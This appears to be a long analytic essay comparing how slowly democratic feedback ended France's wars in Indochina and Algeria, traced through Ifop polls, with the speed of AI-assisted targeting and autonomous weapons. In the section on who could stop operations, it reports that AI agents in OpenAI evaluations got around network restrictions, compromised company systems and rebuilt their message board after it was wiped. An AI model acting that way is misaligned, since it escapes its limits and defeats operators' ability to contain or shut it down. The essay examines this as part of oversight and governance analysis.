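# Speed of Democratic Feedback and the Tempo of AI-Driven Operations

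## The question and the intervals that decide it

Voters, legislatures and public inquiries in a democracy can end a war or any other state operation, but they need time. France fought in Indochina from 1946 to 1954 and in Algeria from 1954 to 1962. The French public turned against both wars during those years, and French governments eventually gave up both territories. Military software now works much faster. According to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*, the Maven Smart System, the targeting platform that the United States has used in its war with Iran, can propose up to 1,000 targets an hour. Some AI systems also act without waiting for approval. The question is whether the kind of public correction that ended the French wars could come before operations at this pace produced irreversible results.

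Historians call the home country of an empire its metropole, and metropolitan opinion is opinion in that country. The term fits the French case because the voters and deputies of metropolitan France, who could end the wars, lived far from the fighting, while most of the people who lived amid it had little or no say in Paris. The term can also apply loosely to American opinion about a war in the Persian Gulf.

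Democratic feedback is the process by which an operation's results become known at home, change opinion, and lead elected bodies to alter or end the operation. In *The Nerves of Government* (1963), the political scientist Karl Deutsch described government as a feedback system. He compared governing to steering a ship, where the helmsman corrects the course based on where the ship's last movement took it, and he included lag among the factors that determine how well the steering works. Powell (1985), in *An Analysis of Congressional Process*, sketched a computer model of the US Congress following Deutsch's approach. Delays are critical in her model and make the system oscillate, much as a ship weaves when the helmsman corrects each drift too late.

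Decision tempo is how quickly a force or organisation moves from information to action, relative to its opponent or its overseers. Armed forces mostly care about the opponent. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* quotes a message from Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, saying that AI tools let leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". Arguments about hyperwar, John Allen and Amir Husain's term for war in which AI automates most decisions, take the same reasoning further. But the equipment that lets a force outpace its enemy can also let it outpace its own parliament, even if nobody intends that.

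Machine speed means that software selects or carries out actions faster than a person can review each one. Cooper has said that AI can turn hours or days of work into seconds, while people still make the final decision on what to shoot, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Whether people can review at that pace depends on staffing as well as software. At 1,000 proposals an hour, a single reviewer has 3.6 seconds for each, and a hundred reviewers have six minutes. Staffing has been going down. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites an assessment of US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which a corps using Maven matched the performance of a celebrated Iraq war targeting cell with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. At 1,000 proposals an hour, twenty people would have 72 seconds for each. That figure gives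 only a sense of scale, because 1,000 an hour is a ceiling and not a routine workload.

The point of no return is the moment after which nobody can reverse a result, or after which the public can no longer order its reversal. *The date of AI Takeover*, a Center on Long-Term Risk essay about a far more drastic scenario, parallels the second half of this definition. It treats the day people lose the ability to change the outcome as the date that matters, and that day may fall years before anything visible happens. The essay allows that people's influence might decline over several years. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, in the Institute for Security and Technology's *An AI Loss of Control “Warning Shot”* (2026), similarly describes present-day loss of control over AI as a gradual erosion of human oversight.

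### The four parts of the feedback delay

Call the time from an operation's start to its actual halt or change through democratic feedback the feedback delay, D. It has four parts. Each one runs from the end of the one before, so they add up:

D = notice + judgement + decision + compliance

Notice is the time until the public learns what happened. Secrecy and failure to understand events both lengthen it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from the company's own AI agents in May 2026 but grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July. The public could hardly have known sooner than the engineers did.

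The judgement delay is the time people take to form an opinion after the facts become public. They may know about a war for a long time before they decide they want it to stop, as French voters did.

The decision delay lasts until an election, a vote or an inquiry responds to the new opinion. Calendars and procedure determine much of its length. Major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement, while the best AI systems improve from month to month, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Oversight between elections can be just as slow. A parliament that checks only once a session whether anyone is overseeing algorithmic systems "is reviewing a historical record", according to *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026).

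Compliance is the time the executive and its forces take to obey. It is easy to overlook because a vote appears to settle the matter. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* points out that the US Congress cannot legally enforce its statutes against an executive that refuses to follow them, so it has to impose compliance through appropriations, oversight or even impeachment. Spending limits and impeachment need further votes, so a refusal can send the process back to the decision stage.

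Others have divided similar delays differently. Economists separate the time a government takes to recognise a shock and choose a response from the time the response takes to work. In *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, Liu (2026) writes about robots in the economy and distinguishes an observational lag (seeing the change), an institutional lag (responding to it) and a distributive lag (getting help to the people it hurts). Liu also holds that public statements and preliminary consultations do not end a lag. It makes sense to apply the same rule to D, so that it ends only when the operation stops or changes, even if there has already been a fierce debate or a critical report.

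Liu builds on the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology is easiest to shape before anyone fully knows its consequences and hardest to control once they are clear. Military operations pose a similar problem, since the public tends to know most about an operation when the least of it can still be prevented.

D can shrink if a government that fears the next election pulls back before it, or if one shocking event settles opinion in days. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) raises a more radical possibility, in which AI delegates extrapolate what a population would approve and use this to regulate other AI systems at those systems' pace. That would cut the judgement delay to almost nothing by replacing the public's judgement with a forecast of it. It is unclear whether voters would accept the forecast as their own.

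### In time, and at what cost

Let T be the time from the operation's start to the point of no return. Feedback prevents the result only if D is shorter than T. Suppose D is 18 months. If T is three years, a public that changes its mind can still prevent the result, but if T is three weeks, the same institutions can only hold an inquiry afterward.

Rosenbacke and colleagues state the condition in words: where nobody can reverse a decision, meaningful control exists only if someone can prevent or constrain it before its consequences become effectively irreversible. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a related gap between what AI systems can do and society's capacity to control them, but concede that it is conceptual shorthand because neither quantity has an agreed measure. D and T at least share a unit, and past wars give some idea of D. But T may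 become clear only afterwards, and where influence erodes gradually, there may be no single date to find.

A single operation also has many results, each with its own T. A government can unfreeze a bank account after a year. A death is final at once, so no feedback, however fast, comes in time for the first strike. On the first day of the air war against Iran, strikes killed at least 175 people at a school next to a Revolutionary Guard base, reportedly because of out-of-date intelligence, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026). Public opinion could affect only what came after. For losses of that sort one needs a second quantity, the harm done before the halt:

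harm before halt = rate of irreversible acts × D

In an invented example, an operation commits 10 irreversible acts a day and democratic feedback halts it after 60 days, by which time it has committed 600. If software raises the rate to 1,000 a day and the halt still takes 60 days, the total is 60,000. Holding the faster operation to 600 acts would require halting it in a little over 14 hours. Even cutting D to 30 days, which would be a remarkable reform for any parliament, would leave 30,000. Comparing D with T does not reveal this difference, because if T is a year, feedback arrives in time in both cases.

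Real operations do not keep a constant rate. The United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, by CSIS's account. After three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 a day, on an estimate from the same institute that Al-Monitor (2026) reports. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, gave a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days, which averages about 340 a day. When the rate varies, the harm before the halt is the sum of each day's acts up to the halt, and a campaign that opens at its fastest does a large share of its damage before any of the four delays has run its course. (Strikes are not the same as mistakes, and some hit things that a country can rebuild. The sum counts the irreversible acts that feedback came too late to prevent, whether or not the public would have wanted to prevent them.)

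In defence of faster targeting, Stanley argues that people and machines checking each other could reduce errors and save lives, and CSIS holds that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without a loss of rigour. They may be right about the share of strikes that go wrong, but if the number of strikes rises a hundredfold and that share halves, there are still fifty times as many errors. A better argument is that a fast campaign is a short one. A force that works through the same list of targets in a tenth of the time does no more damage in total. That seems correct, but the campaign may be over before democratic feedback has played any part in it.

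The four delays and the two calculations are a way to organize this question, not an established model, and no one has fitted them to data. They are useful mainly for showing which durations one needs to know.

### Who could stop what

Arguments about military and runaway AI often conflate three situations in which different institutions have the power to halt operations. Congress's record on Iran, for instance, is relevant to how a legislature restrains a war its own government chose to fight, but has little relevance to software that has escaped the control of the company running it.

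In the first situation, an AI decision-support system proposes targets or courses of action for a human commander to approve. Maven is the leading example. Its computer-vision models mark possible targets in satellite and drone images, people check the labels, and a user chooses among the available weapons and orders the strike. *Governing Acceleration*, an essay in the Oxford Political Review by the Oxford student Anisha Mohammed, argues that acceleration rather than autonomy defines such systems, and that the shorter decision cycle leaves less time for outside scrutiny.

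Because a person orders each strike, the commander can withhold the order and the president can call off the campaign. Congress can refuse money or authority, and voters can replace both president and Congress. The approval of individual strikes is the weak check. The Ukrainian AI-governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn told a congressional human rights commission in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Military Times, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). She said the person approving a strike often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation. If so, the only check fast enough to stop a single strike may not work, leaving correction to the slower institutions.

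AI can also act within an operation that people have ordered. An autonomous weapon, unlike Maven, selects and engages targets itself once someone has launched it. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires such weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon has asked for $55 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in fiscal year 2027, up from $225 million the year before. Senator Joni Ernst said in May 2026 that the department was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate". Undersecretary Emil Michael agreed that the policy "absolutely needs updating", in an exchange reported in The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*.

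One of Michael's examples was a space-based interceptor meant to hit a missile in the first 90 seconds after launch. No elected body can halt an engagement that lasts 90 seconds. The President and Congress can forbid the next use, or decide beforehand what the weapon may attack. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, for example, would bar autonomous systems from lethal strikes without human authorisation, according to MeriTalk. Between launch and impact, only a commander with a working link to the weapon, or a limit built into it beforehand, can stop it.

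The remaining situation is AI that acts against its operators' wishes. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got around network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. No government had ordered the operation, so legislatures had no order to revoke. The company that runs the computers is the first able to stop such agents, and the owner of a system under attack can try to shut them out.

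American governments still lack emergency powers designed for this. Two members of the House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a large developer to slow, suspend or shut down a model, as the Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains. The developer would carry out the order itself, since the bill gives officials no direct access to its servers. California's administration proposed a similar power for the state in November, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Neither proposal was law on 23 November 2026, when Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* appeared.

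Compliance requires the company both to obey the government and to be able to stop its software. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cautions that kill switches and rollbacks might not be effective against AI agents, particularly those that take irreversible actions. OpenAI encountered this problem on a small scale. It rebuilt the service its agents had been using and wiped their message board, but Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the agents built a new board within days of the evaluations restarting.

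## When French opinion turned against the wars in Indochina and Algeria, and when policy followed

The French polling institute Ifop asked people about the wars in Indochina and Algeria while France was still fighting them. Its polls roughly show how long metropolitan opinion took to turn and how long governments then took to act. Within about three years of the start of each war, more people wanted to end it than to fight on, and each war continued for roughly five years after that. Both numbers depend on which poll one treats as the turning point, and the polls are hard to compare.

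### The Indochina polls

The war between France and the Viet Minh, Ho Chi Minh's communist-led independence movement, began at the end of 1946. In January 1947, 58% of people in France thought Indochina would stay in the French Union, the association of France with its overseas territories, and 12% thought it would leave. Ifop's *1945-1954 : La Guerre d’Indochine* (2014), which republishes the institute's polls on the war, includes five rounds of a question about what France should do in Indochina.

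| What should France do in Indochina? (%) | July 1947 | July 1949 | Oct 1950 | May 1953 | Feb 1954 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore order, continue the war, send reinforcements | 37 | 19 | 27 | 15 | 7 |
| Negotiate with the Viet Minh | 15 | – | 24 | 35 | 42 |
| Stop the war and recognise independence | 22 | 38 | – | – | – |
| Abandon Indochina, bring the troops home | – | 11 | 18 | 15 | 18 |
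| Other answers | 5 | 7 | 11 | 12 | 4 |
| No opinion | 21 | 25 | 20 | 23 | 29 |

Support for restoring order by force roughly halved between 1947 and 1949, partly recovered in 1950 and had almost vanished by February 1954. The other rows are harder to compare because, in at least the first three rounds, people answered in their own words and Ifop sorted the answers into categories that changed from one round to the next. In July 1949, 38% wanted to stop the war and recognise Vietnam's independence. Fifteen months later that category was gone, and 24% were in a category for negotiating, which had no entry in 1949. Ifop's coders probably filed similar answers under a different label, so the change is not good evidence that more than a third of the country had dropped the idea of independence.

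Adding up everyone who wanted to negotiate, stop or leave is a safer way to follow the trend. The total was 37% in 1947, 49% in 1949, 42% in 1950, 50% in 1953 and 60% in 1954. Ifop uses the same sum in its headline, reporting that 60% of French people in February 1954 wanted talks and an end to the war, even if that meant recognising Vietnam's independence. But the 60% combines 42% for negotiating and 18% for abandoning Indochina, and neither category mentioned recognition.

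The wider group counted in the sum shrank between 1949 and 1950, while support for force grew by eight points. Ifop wrote in its own commentary that the wish to negotiate grew after the French defeat at Cao Bang in October 1950. This is true of the negotiating category taken alone, which had stood at 15% in 1947.

By April 1951 opinion seemed to have reversed. Asked what France should do, 32% wanted to send reinforcements and 26% wanted to withdraw the troops. Ifop credits the change to General Jean de Lattre de Tassigny, who had taken command in Indochina and won a series of battles early that year. That may be right, but the published answers have no category for negotiation, and 37% of people gave no opinion, more than in any of the five rounds above. Some people who would have asked for talks in 1950 may have given no opinion in 1951.

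Opinion also differed by party, which national totals don't show. In October 1950, 96% of Communist voters wanted to negotiate or leave. Socialists leaned the same way by 45% to 27%, but in every party further to the right, more supporters wanted to restore order than to negotiate or leave. Communist opinion had little effect on policy because the other parties kept the Communists out of government. Even Pierre Mendès France, the prime minister who ended the war in Indochina, refused to accept Communist votes for his appointment. *The Ambassador in France (Dillon) to the Department of State* (Dillon, 1954) records a conversation in which the French president praised this refusal.

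By May 1953, talks or withdrawal were the most popular options among supporters of every party except the RPF, Charles de Gaulle's movement. May 1953 is arguably a better date for the turn in opinion than July 1949, because parties that could form a government now had their own voters calling for an end to the war in Indochina.

These voters paid little attention to the war, though. In May 1953, 30% of people regularly followed news of it in the papers and 22% never did. By February 1954, in the war's eighth year, 23% followed it regularly and 32% never did. UQAM's *Public Opinion, French*, an entry in a Quebec university's dictionary of the war, attributes the indifference to the small number of Europeans in Indochina (some 40,000), the use of professional and largely non-French troops, and the effort of rebuilding France after 1945. Ruscio's *L'opinion française et la guerre d'Indochine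 (1945-1954)* (1991) examined the same polls and also found relative indifference, with neither supporters nor opponents of the war ever winning overwhelming approval.

A deputy who ignored the 60% therefore probably risked little. The war became urgent at home only in the summer of 1954, after the army had lost the fortified camp of Dien Bien Phu. Ifop then asked which of four problems the new government had to solve first, and 77% chose Indochina.

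### The Algeria polls

The war in Algeria affected many more French families. France sent conscripts to fight, and about a million Europeans lived in the territory. France had begun conquering Algeria in 1830 and governed it as a set of French departments. The National Liberation Front (FLN) began its uprising on 1 November 1954. Two questions in Ifop's *De 1955 à 1959, l’évolution de l’opinion sur la situation en Algérie* (2014) come closest to measuring a turn in opinion. In one, respondents had to choose between independence and military repression. In the other, from 1958, they said whether they thought France would have to grant independence sooner or later.

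| Date | What Ifop asked | Independence (%) | Repression, or disagree (%) | Other or no opinion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 1956 | If things got much worse: negotiate independence, or use every military means? | 39 | 39 | 22 |
| July 1956 | Same question | 45 | 23 | 32 |
| July 1957 | If one had to choose: total independence, or crush the rebellion? | 38 | 36 | 26 |
| August 1958 | Will France have to grant independence sooner or later? | 41 | 36 | 23 |
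| February 1959 | Same question | 51 | 29 | 20 |

On these figures, the public was evenly split in the spring of 1956, leaned clearly towards independence that summer, and was evenly split again a year later. But some of this movement probably comes from how Ifop asked the questions. It recorded 12% of answers as "other" in July 1956 and none in April. Many of these answers described conditions for a negotiation. One person, for example, wanted to negotiate independence but keep the ports. If interviewers pressed such people to choose in April but not in July, the fall in support for repression from 39% to 23% would look larger than it was.

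The 1957 question was also harsher. It asked about giving Algeria total independence outright, whereas the earlier version described negotiating with the rebels to grant independence in a situation that had already become much worse. A two-point lead is too small to mean much in a poll of ordinary size, so the July 1957 result shows only that neither side was clearly ahead.

When Ifop asked another question that same month with three options, only 18% chose complete independence. Another 36% wanted to treat Algeria as ordinary French departments with equal rights for all inhabitants, and 34% wanted to give it wide autonomy inside the French Republic. So support for independence in July 1957 was either 18% or 38%, depending on whether people could choose a middle way. About half of those who preferred independence to all-out war would presumably have liked something else better, but their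 choice between those two still mattered because the FLN was not offering a middle way.

The questions of August 1958 and February 1959 have the opposite weakness, because someone who agrees that independence will have to come sooner or later may be predicting it without wanting it. In August 1958, 52% approved of integrating Algeria's nine million Muslims with equal rights and duties, and more than a third of those who approved also agreed that independence would eventually have to come. The rise from 41% to 51% is still the most reliable change in the table, because it comes from the same question asked six months apart. In February 1959, 52% also favoured negotiating with the FLN, and 27% opposed it.

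Ifop found that 53% of people wanted the government to seek talks with the leaders of the Algerian rebellion, while 29% were against and 18% were undecided. One of its tables dates these results to July 1956 and another to July 1957. Ifop's text supports 1956. If that is correct, a majority wanted talks within 20 months of the first attacks, and support then fell to 45% by September 1957. If the true date is 1957, the majority came a year later and the fall took two months. In January 1958, 56% wanted talks aimed at a ceasefire.

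Some contemporaries saw no turn at all. TIME's *France*, an article on a special session of the French parliament that another TIME report places around September 1957, said that pollsters had regularly asked the French for two years to choose between independence and continued war, and that 70% "have stuck to fighting on". But in Ifop's forced choice, support for the military option never rose above 39%. The magazine may have relied on another pollster, or somebody may have misread a question about Algeria's status as one about the war, since the two groups who wanted to keep Algeria French in July 1957, 36% and 34%, add up to exactly 70%. This second explanation is a guess, but the mistake is easy to make, because most people who wanted Algeria to stay French could also tell a pollster that they wanted talks.

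A 1957 letter from Paris in Partisan Review claimed that two years earlier four-fifths of French citizens had not doubted that their country's actions in Algeria were legitimate, and that everything had since changed. Ifop's polls suggest a slower change. Between October 1955 and September 1957, the share who wanted to keep Algeria as French departments fell from 47% to 36%, while the share who would accept a looser or different tie rose from 26% to 40%.

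### How long the lag was

By the definition of the feedback delay, the clock stops when the operation does. France accepted the Geneva terms for Indochina on 21 July 1954, about 91 months after the war began. The ceasefire in Algeria came in March 1962, after about 88 months. These are the months before and after each poll that might count as the turn:

| Poll taken as the turn | Months from the start of the war | Months to its end |
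|---|---|---|
| Indochina, July 1949: 38% for stopping the war, 19% for force | 31 | 60 |
| Indochina, May 1953: talks or withdrawal lead in nearly every party | 77 | 14 |
| Indochina, February 1954: 60% for talks or withdrawal | 86 | 5 |
| Algeria, July 1956: independence leads 45 to 23 | 20 | 68 |
| Algeria, July 1957: independence leads 38 to 36 | 32 | 56 |
| Algeria, February 1959: 51% expect to have to grant independence | 51 | 37 |

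For Indochina, the gap between opinion and policy was five years on one reading and five months on another. Ifop sees a majority forming for an end to the fighting as early as July 1949, but also describes negotiation as having won people over by May 1953. For Algeria, Ifop's *Accords d'Evian* calls 1957 the turning point, because people who wanted to keep Algeria as French departments then lost their lead to people who would accept looser ties. Only a small minority chose independence at that time, unless the pollster ruled out every other option.

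In each war, the delays for judgement, decision and compliance together came to about seven and a half years, whichever poll is used to date the turn in opinion. The choice of poll only changes how much of that time is attributed to voters and how much to institutions. If opinion on Indochina turned in 1949, French institutions took five years to respond, but if it turned in 1953, voters accounted for most of the delay.

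Both wars probably followed the same pattern: within three years a plurality favored ending the war, a firm majority took several more years to form, and the government acted only after it had formed. If so, the plurality was a weak signal. It could fade, as it seems to have done in 1951 and 1957, and a government that hoped for better news from the front had some reason to wait.

### How the Assembly ended the war in Indochina

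The French National Assembly moved quickly once it decided to act on Indochina. Dien Bien Phu fell on 7 May 1954, and Joseph Laniel's government resigned on 12 June after losing a vote of confidence. According to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*, the US embassy in Paris took the vote to mean that the Assembly wanted France to lower its terms at the peace conference already under way in Geneva. Within a week the deputies had made Pierre Mendès France prime minister by 419 votes to 47, with many abstentions. (American records date the vote to both 17 and 18 June.) He had promised to resign if he could not get a ceasefire on reasonable terms by 20 July. France accepted the terms on 21 July, 39 days after Laniel's resignation and the same day as the *Radio address given by Pierre Mendès France (21 July 1954)*.

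The deadline helped hold Mendès France's majority together. Dillon reported on 28 June that the traditional right definitely opposed the new government and was voting for it only to give him a free hand until 20 July. Opponents could let him try, since failure would remove him within weeks. The deadline's effect at Geneva was less certain. An Irish diplomat wrote, in a dispatch published in Documents on Irish Foreign Policy, that some observers thought a fixed date put France unnecessarily in the hands of the Communist side, while others considered a time limit a useful weapon.

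The public accepted the ceasefire without enthusiasm. In August and September 1954, 58% agreed that its terms were the best France could have hoped for in the circumstances, and 11% called them a capitulation.

### Why Algeria took longer

Voters had an early chance to change policy in Algeria, and the result was a larger war. According to Evans in *France 1956*, France held a general election on 2 January 1956, and that year was a turning point in the conflict. *Algeria and France*, an article written during the war, reports that Communists, Socialists and Radicals all campaigned mainly on peace in Algeria, and attributes the left's success largely to this promise. The Socialist Guy Mollet formed a government on 2 February. Four days later he visited Algiers, where supporters of French Algeria met him with violence, according to *Torture in Algeria*, a page by the International Committee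 of the Red Cross.

On 12 March 1956, ten weeks after the election, the Assembly voted special powers for Algeria, as CVCE's *Chronology of events in Algeria (1954–1962)* records. Mollet had favoured negotiation, but his government stepped up military action and sent more than 400,000 conscripts, according to CVCE's *The Algerian powder keg*.

In one respect, the government was defying its voters. In April 1956, Ifop found 48% against sending most of the young men then doing their military service to Algeria, and 37% in favour. But the election had shown only that people wanted the war to end, not whether they would accept Algerian independence or what else they would give up for peace. In February, 49% still wanted to keep Algeria as French departments, and only 25% would accept looser ties. Mollet had also proposed a ceasefire, which the FLN had rejected.

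Party politics then absorbed much of the discontent. In 1957 the Radical Party severely condemned the government's Algerian policy but, in the same compromise motion, allowed its ministers to stay in the government, according to the letter in Partisan Review (1957). Later that year, Ifop broke down by party its question forcing a choice between independence and crushing the rebellion. Communists chose independence by 89% to 2%, and Radicals were almost evenly divided. Socialists, whose party had led the government from February 1956 to May 1957, preferred crushing the rebellion by 48% to 31%. The country as a whole was evenly split, but as with Indochina, the national result owed much to voters whose party had no share in government.

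Cabinets did not last long enough to change course either. Mollet's government fell in May 1957, Maurice Bourgès-Maunoury's that September and Félix Gaillard's in April 1958, according to the Musée de l'Armée, the French army museum. Public confidence in the government's handling of Algeria dropped from 39% in March 1957 to 26% in September.

According to *How Democracies Lose Small Wars*, successive governments had described events in Algeria to the public as police operations against bands of outlaws, which made it harder for people to see what kind of war they were paying for. In January 1957 General Jacques Massu's paratroopers took charge of keeping order in Algiers. The historian Raphaëlle Branche describes in *Torturer des terroristes ?* how France used torture on a massive scale during the war.

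A government commission for the safeguarding of human rights investigated the conduct of the security forces, and *Le Monde* published its report in December 1957, eleven months after the paratroopers had taken over. The Spectator's *Algerian Atrocities* (1957) found the report disappointing. The report described some incidents, such as the suffocation of prisoners in a wine cellar, and blamed them on inexperienced young officers. It hardly mentioned the many people, including Maurice Audin, who had vanished or died in unexplained circumstances after the paratroopers arrested them.

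Massu's campaign in Algiers had ended in October, so even a thorough report published in December would have come too late for those who had disappeared. Parliament was far slower. In October 2001, 39 years after the war ended, a National Assembly committee was still reporting on whether to set up an inquiry into arbitrary arrests, torture and summary executions (Feidt, 2001, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des lois constitutionnelles*).

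The people carrying out the war stopped a prime minister who might finally have negotiated. Pierre Pflimlin, a known advocate of talks with the FLN, was about to take office on 13 May 1958. That day, supporters of French Algeria seized power in Algiers and formed a Committee of Public Safety under Massu, backed by General Raoul Salan, the commander-in-chief. Chemins de mémoire's *1958 A new Republic at war*, a French government history page, calls this a coup prompted by Pflimlin's imminent appointment. Under pressure from Salan, President René Coty called on de Gaulle, who took office on 1 June and received full powers the next day.

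Four months earlier, 56% of people had wanted ceasefire talks, but the public did not see the crisis as the army blocking what it wanted. In August 1958, 55% told Ifop that the army's role since 13 May had been useful to France, and 17% called it harmful. Many people evidently approved of the coup because it had brought back de Gaulle, whom 68% then trusted to settle the Algerian problem. They may have thought he was the quickest way to peace, while the officers who had helped him to power expected him to keep Algeria.

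De Gaulle encouraged both hopes for more than a year. On 6 June 1958 he called out "Long live French Algeria" in Mostaganem. In October he offered the FLN an honourable surrender, which it refused. On 16 September 1959 he recognised the Algerians' right to self-determination, with a choice between secession, full integration with France and self-government in association with it. This first major change of policy came 38 months after independence led by 45 to 23 in Ifop's forced-choice question, and seven months after 51% agreed that independence would have to come.

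The war went on for another 30 months. Militants rioted in Algiers in January 1960, and talks with the FLN at Melun failed in June. In a referendum on 8 January 1961, 75% of those who voted backed de Gaulle's policy. TIME called the vote a personal plebiscite that would give him France's prior consent to whatever he did next, whether or not he negotiated with the FLN. It also said that few people understood the propositions. In Algeria, a Muslim woman told a reporter that she was voting because soldiers had told her to.

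Four generals then refused to comply and took power in Algiers on 22 April 1961, holding out until 25 April. CVCE attributes their failure to the conscripts and the general public, who would not follow them. The government had enlarged the war in 1956 by sending conscripts, and five years later a newer intake of conscripts helped a civilian government end it. But obedience remained a problem. In November 1961, only 20% of people told Ifop that the army in Algeria obeyed the government completely, while 43% said it obeyed a little and 17% said not at all.

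Formal negotiations opened at Evian on 20 May 1961 and broke off on 13 June. A second round, at Lugrin in July, also failed. Secret talks in February 1962 led to a last conference in March, and the two sides signed the Evian Accords on 18 March. In a referendum on 8 April, 90.7% of those who voted in France approved them. Algerians voted almost unanimously for independence on 1 July (Ifop's account gives 8 June, which CVCE's chronology contradicts), and France recognised it on 3 July. French troops could stay after independence, because the accords allowed three years for their withdrawal.

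Some of this delay arose outside French democracy, because a government that has decided to negotiate still needs an opponent willing to agree. The FLN put off talks planned at Evian for April 1961 after the French side spoke of also holding discussions with a rival Algerian movement, the MNA. The Spectator's *A Time to Decide* described this as the occasion for the FLN's refusal, but not necessarily the cause. A government would not face this part of the delay with an operation it could switch off on its own.

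### Whether opinion ended the wars

There are good reasons to doubt this section's assumption that public opinion contributed to the two withdrawals, especially the one from Indochina. On 22 July 1954, Mendès France told the Assembly that without an armistice the French forces would have been in great peril, even if he had sent conscripts, according to the newspaper report *Terms Reviewed in France*. TIME quoted him as saying that the terms reflected "losses already suffered or rendered inevitable by the military situation". He had an obvious interest in blaming the military situation for a bad deal, but the dates support him. Public opinion had favoured ending the war for at least a year without changing government policy, whereas the government fell five weeks after the defeat at Dien Bien Phu. According to a later TIME account, Mendès France knew he would become premier once the camp was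 lost.

The Vietnam War Commemoration's *Indochina Phase of the Geneva Conference Begins* recounts that China and the Soviet Union also pressed the Viet Minh to settle at Geneva. French voters had no influence over that. Opinion and the battlefield do not seem to have been separate causes, since support for force appears to have recovered when de Lattre was winning in 1951 and collapsed when the army was not. Defeat probably determined the date of the armistice, but because opinion had already turned, almost nobody in France wanted to respond by fighting on. In February 1954, before the battle of Dien Bien Phu began, only 7% wanted to restore order or send reinforcements.

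Defeat is a much weaker explanation for Algeria, because the French army was winning. Mined and electrified fences along the borders cut the flow of weapons from Tunisia from about 1,000 a month in May 1957 to 100 by early 1958, according to Chemins de mémoire. The offensive that General Maurice Challe launched in 1959 then weakened the FLN's forces inside the country. Yet between August 1958 and February 1959, the share of people who thought France would have to grant independence rose by ten percentage points. Voters had apparently stopped judging the war by military results. In February 1959, 62% saw no change in the situation since de Gaulle's return, and people whose sons were fighting may not have seen the army's gains as success while the war continued.

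This fits the political scientist Gil Merom's argument that democracies lose small wars at home. He argues that a critical minority shifts the contest from the battlefield to public debate, partly by objecting to the brutality that victory would require. If Merom is right, national polls are an imperfect guide to the pressure on a government, because a committed minority can matter more than a majority that rarely reads the news. The revelations about torture would also have had some effect on the war, even though the official inquiry did not.

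Diplomatic pressure is a weaker explanation for France's change of policy than it first appears. France did suffer a serious setback in February 1958, when its aircraft bombed the Tunisian village of Sakiet Sidi Youssef, killing 69 people, and it had to accept British and American mediation. But the UN recognised Algeria's right to independence only in December 1960, more than a year after de Gaulle had offered self-determination. The offer improved France's position, and TIME's *Algeria* observed at the time that it put the FLN at a moral disadvantage. In July 1957, 50% of French voters wanted France to ignore the UN's advice on Algeria, and 18% wanted it to follow that advice.

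The historian Guy Pervillé, whom Chemins de mémoire cites, believes that by June 1958 de Gaulle already expected Algeria to separate from France, though he did not know how. Durez (2021), in *De Gaulle et l’Algérie*, still describes de Gaulle's intentions on returning to power as a mystery. If Pervillé is right, voters did not have to change de Gaulle's mind. He still needed them to overrule the army and the settlers, and he used the referendum of January 1961 for that purpose.

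The majority that agreed independence would have to come also existed before de Gaulle's offer of September 1959, so the offer cannot have created it. Most likely, opinion made withdrawal possible and de Gaulle turned it into policy faster than a less secure leader could have. The three cabinets before him had not dared to withdraw, although the public was nearly as tired of the war then.

The 91 and 88 months therefore reflect more than democratic feedback. Without Dien Bien Phu, the Indochina war might well have lasted longer, since nothing in the polls suggests that the government was about to yield. In Algeria, the officers' revolt of May 1958 may have lengthened the war by bringing down a premier who wanted talks, or shortened it by bringing in the one man who could survive holding them. Two wars in one country are too few to show how fast opinion moves in general, or what moves it.

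In an Ifop poll on 20 March 1962, two days after the signing at Evian, half of French respondents thought France could have reached the agreement sooner (27% said much sooner and 23% a little sooner), while 22% said it could not and 28% had no opinion. In the same poll, 45% thought France could not have reached the agreement without de Gaulle, and 30% thought it could. The public did not necessarily blame France for the delay. When Ifop had asked in January whose intransigence was prolonging the war, 38% named the FLN and 16% named France.

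## What sets the pace at which a public turns against a war

French opinion took years to turn against the wars in Indochina and Algeria, but both were slow wars. If people tire of any war after a certain number of years, a faster operation gets more done before they object. If they respond to losses or events, faster operations should also produce faster opposition. Researchers have tested this mostly on American polls from Korea, Vietnam and Iraq, and they still disagree about what changed opinion.

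### Mueller's equation

In 1971 the political scientist John Mueller gathered all the polls he could find on American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam. He compared each result with the number of Americans killed, wounded or missing by the date of the poll. *Mueller*, a course page by Janda that reprints part of Mueller's article, gives the equations Mueller fitted. In them, C is this casualty total and the logarithm is to base 10.

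| | Korea | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| Poll results used | 25 | 22 |
| Support (%) | 114.46 − 14.89 × log C | 121.68 − 15.76 × log C |
| Opposition (%) | −16.12 + 12.02 × log C | −52.05 + 19.43 × log C |
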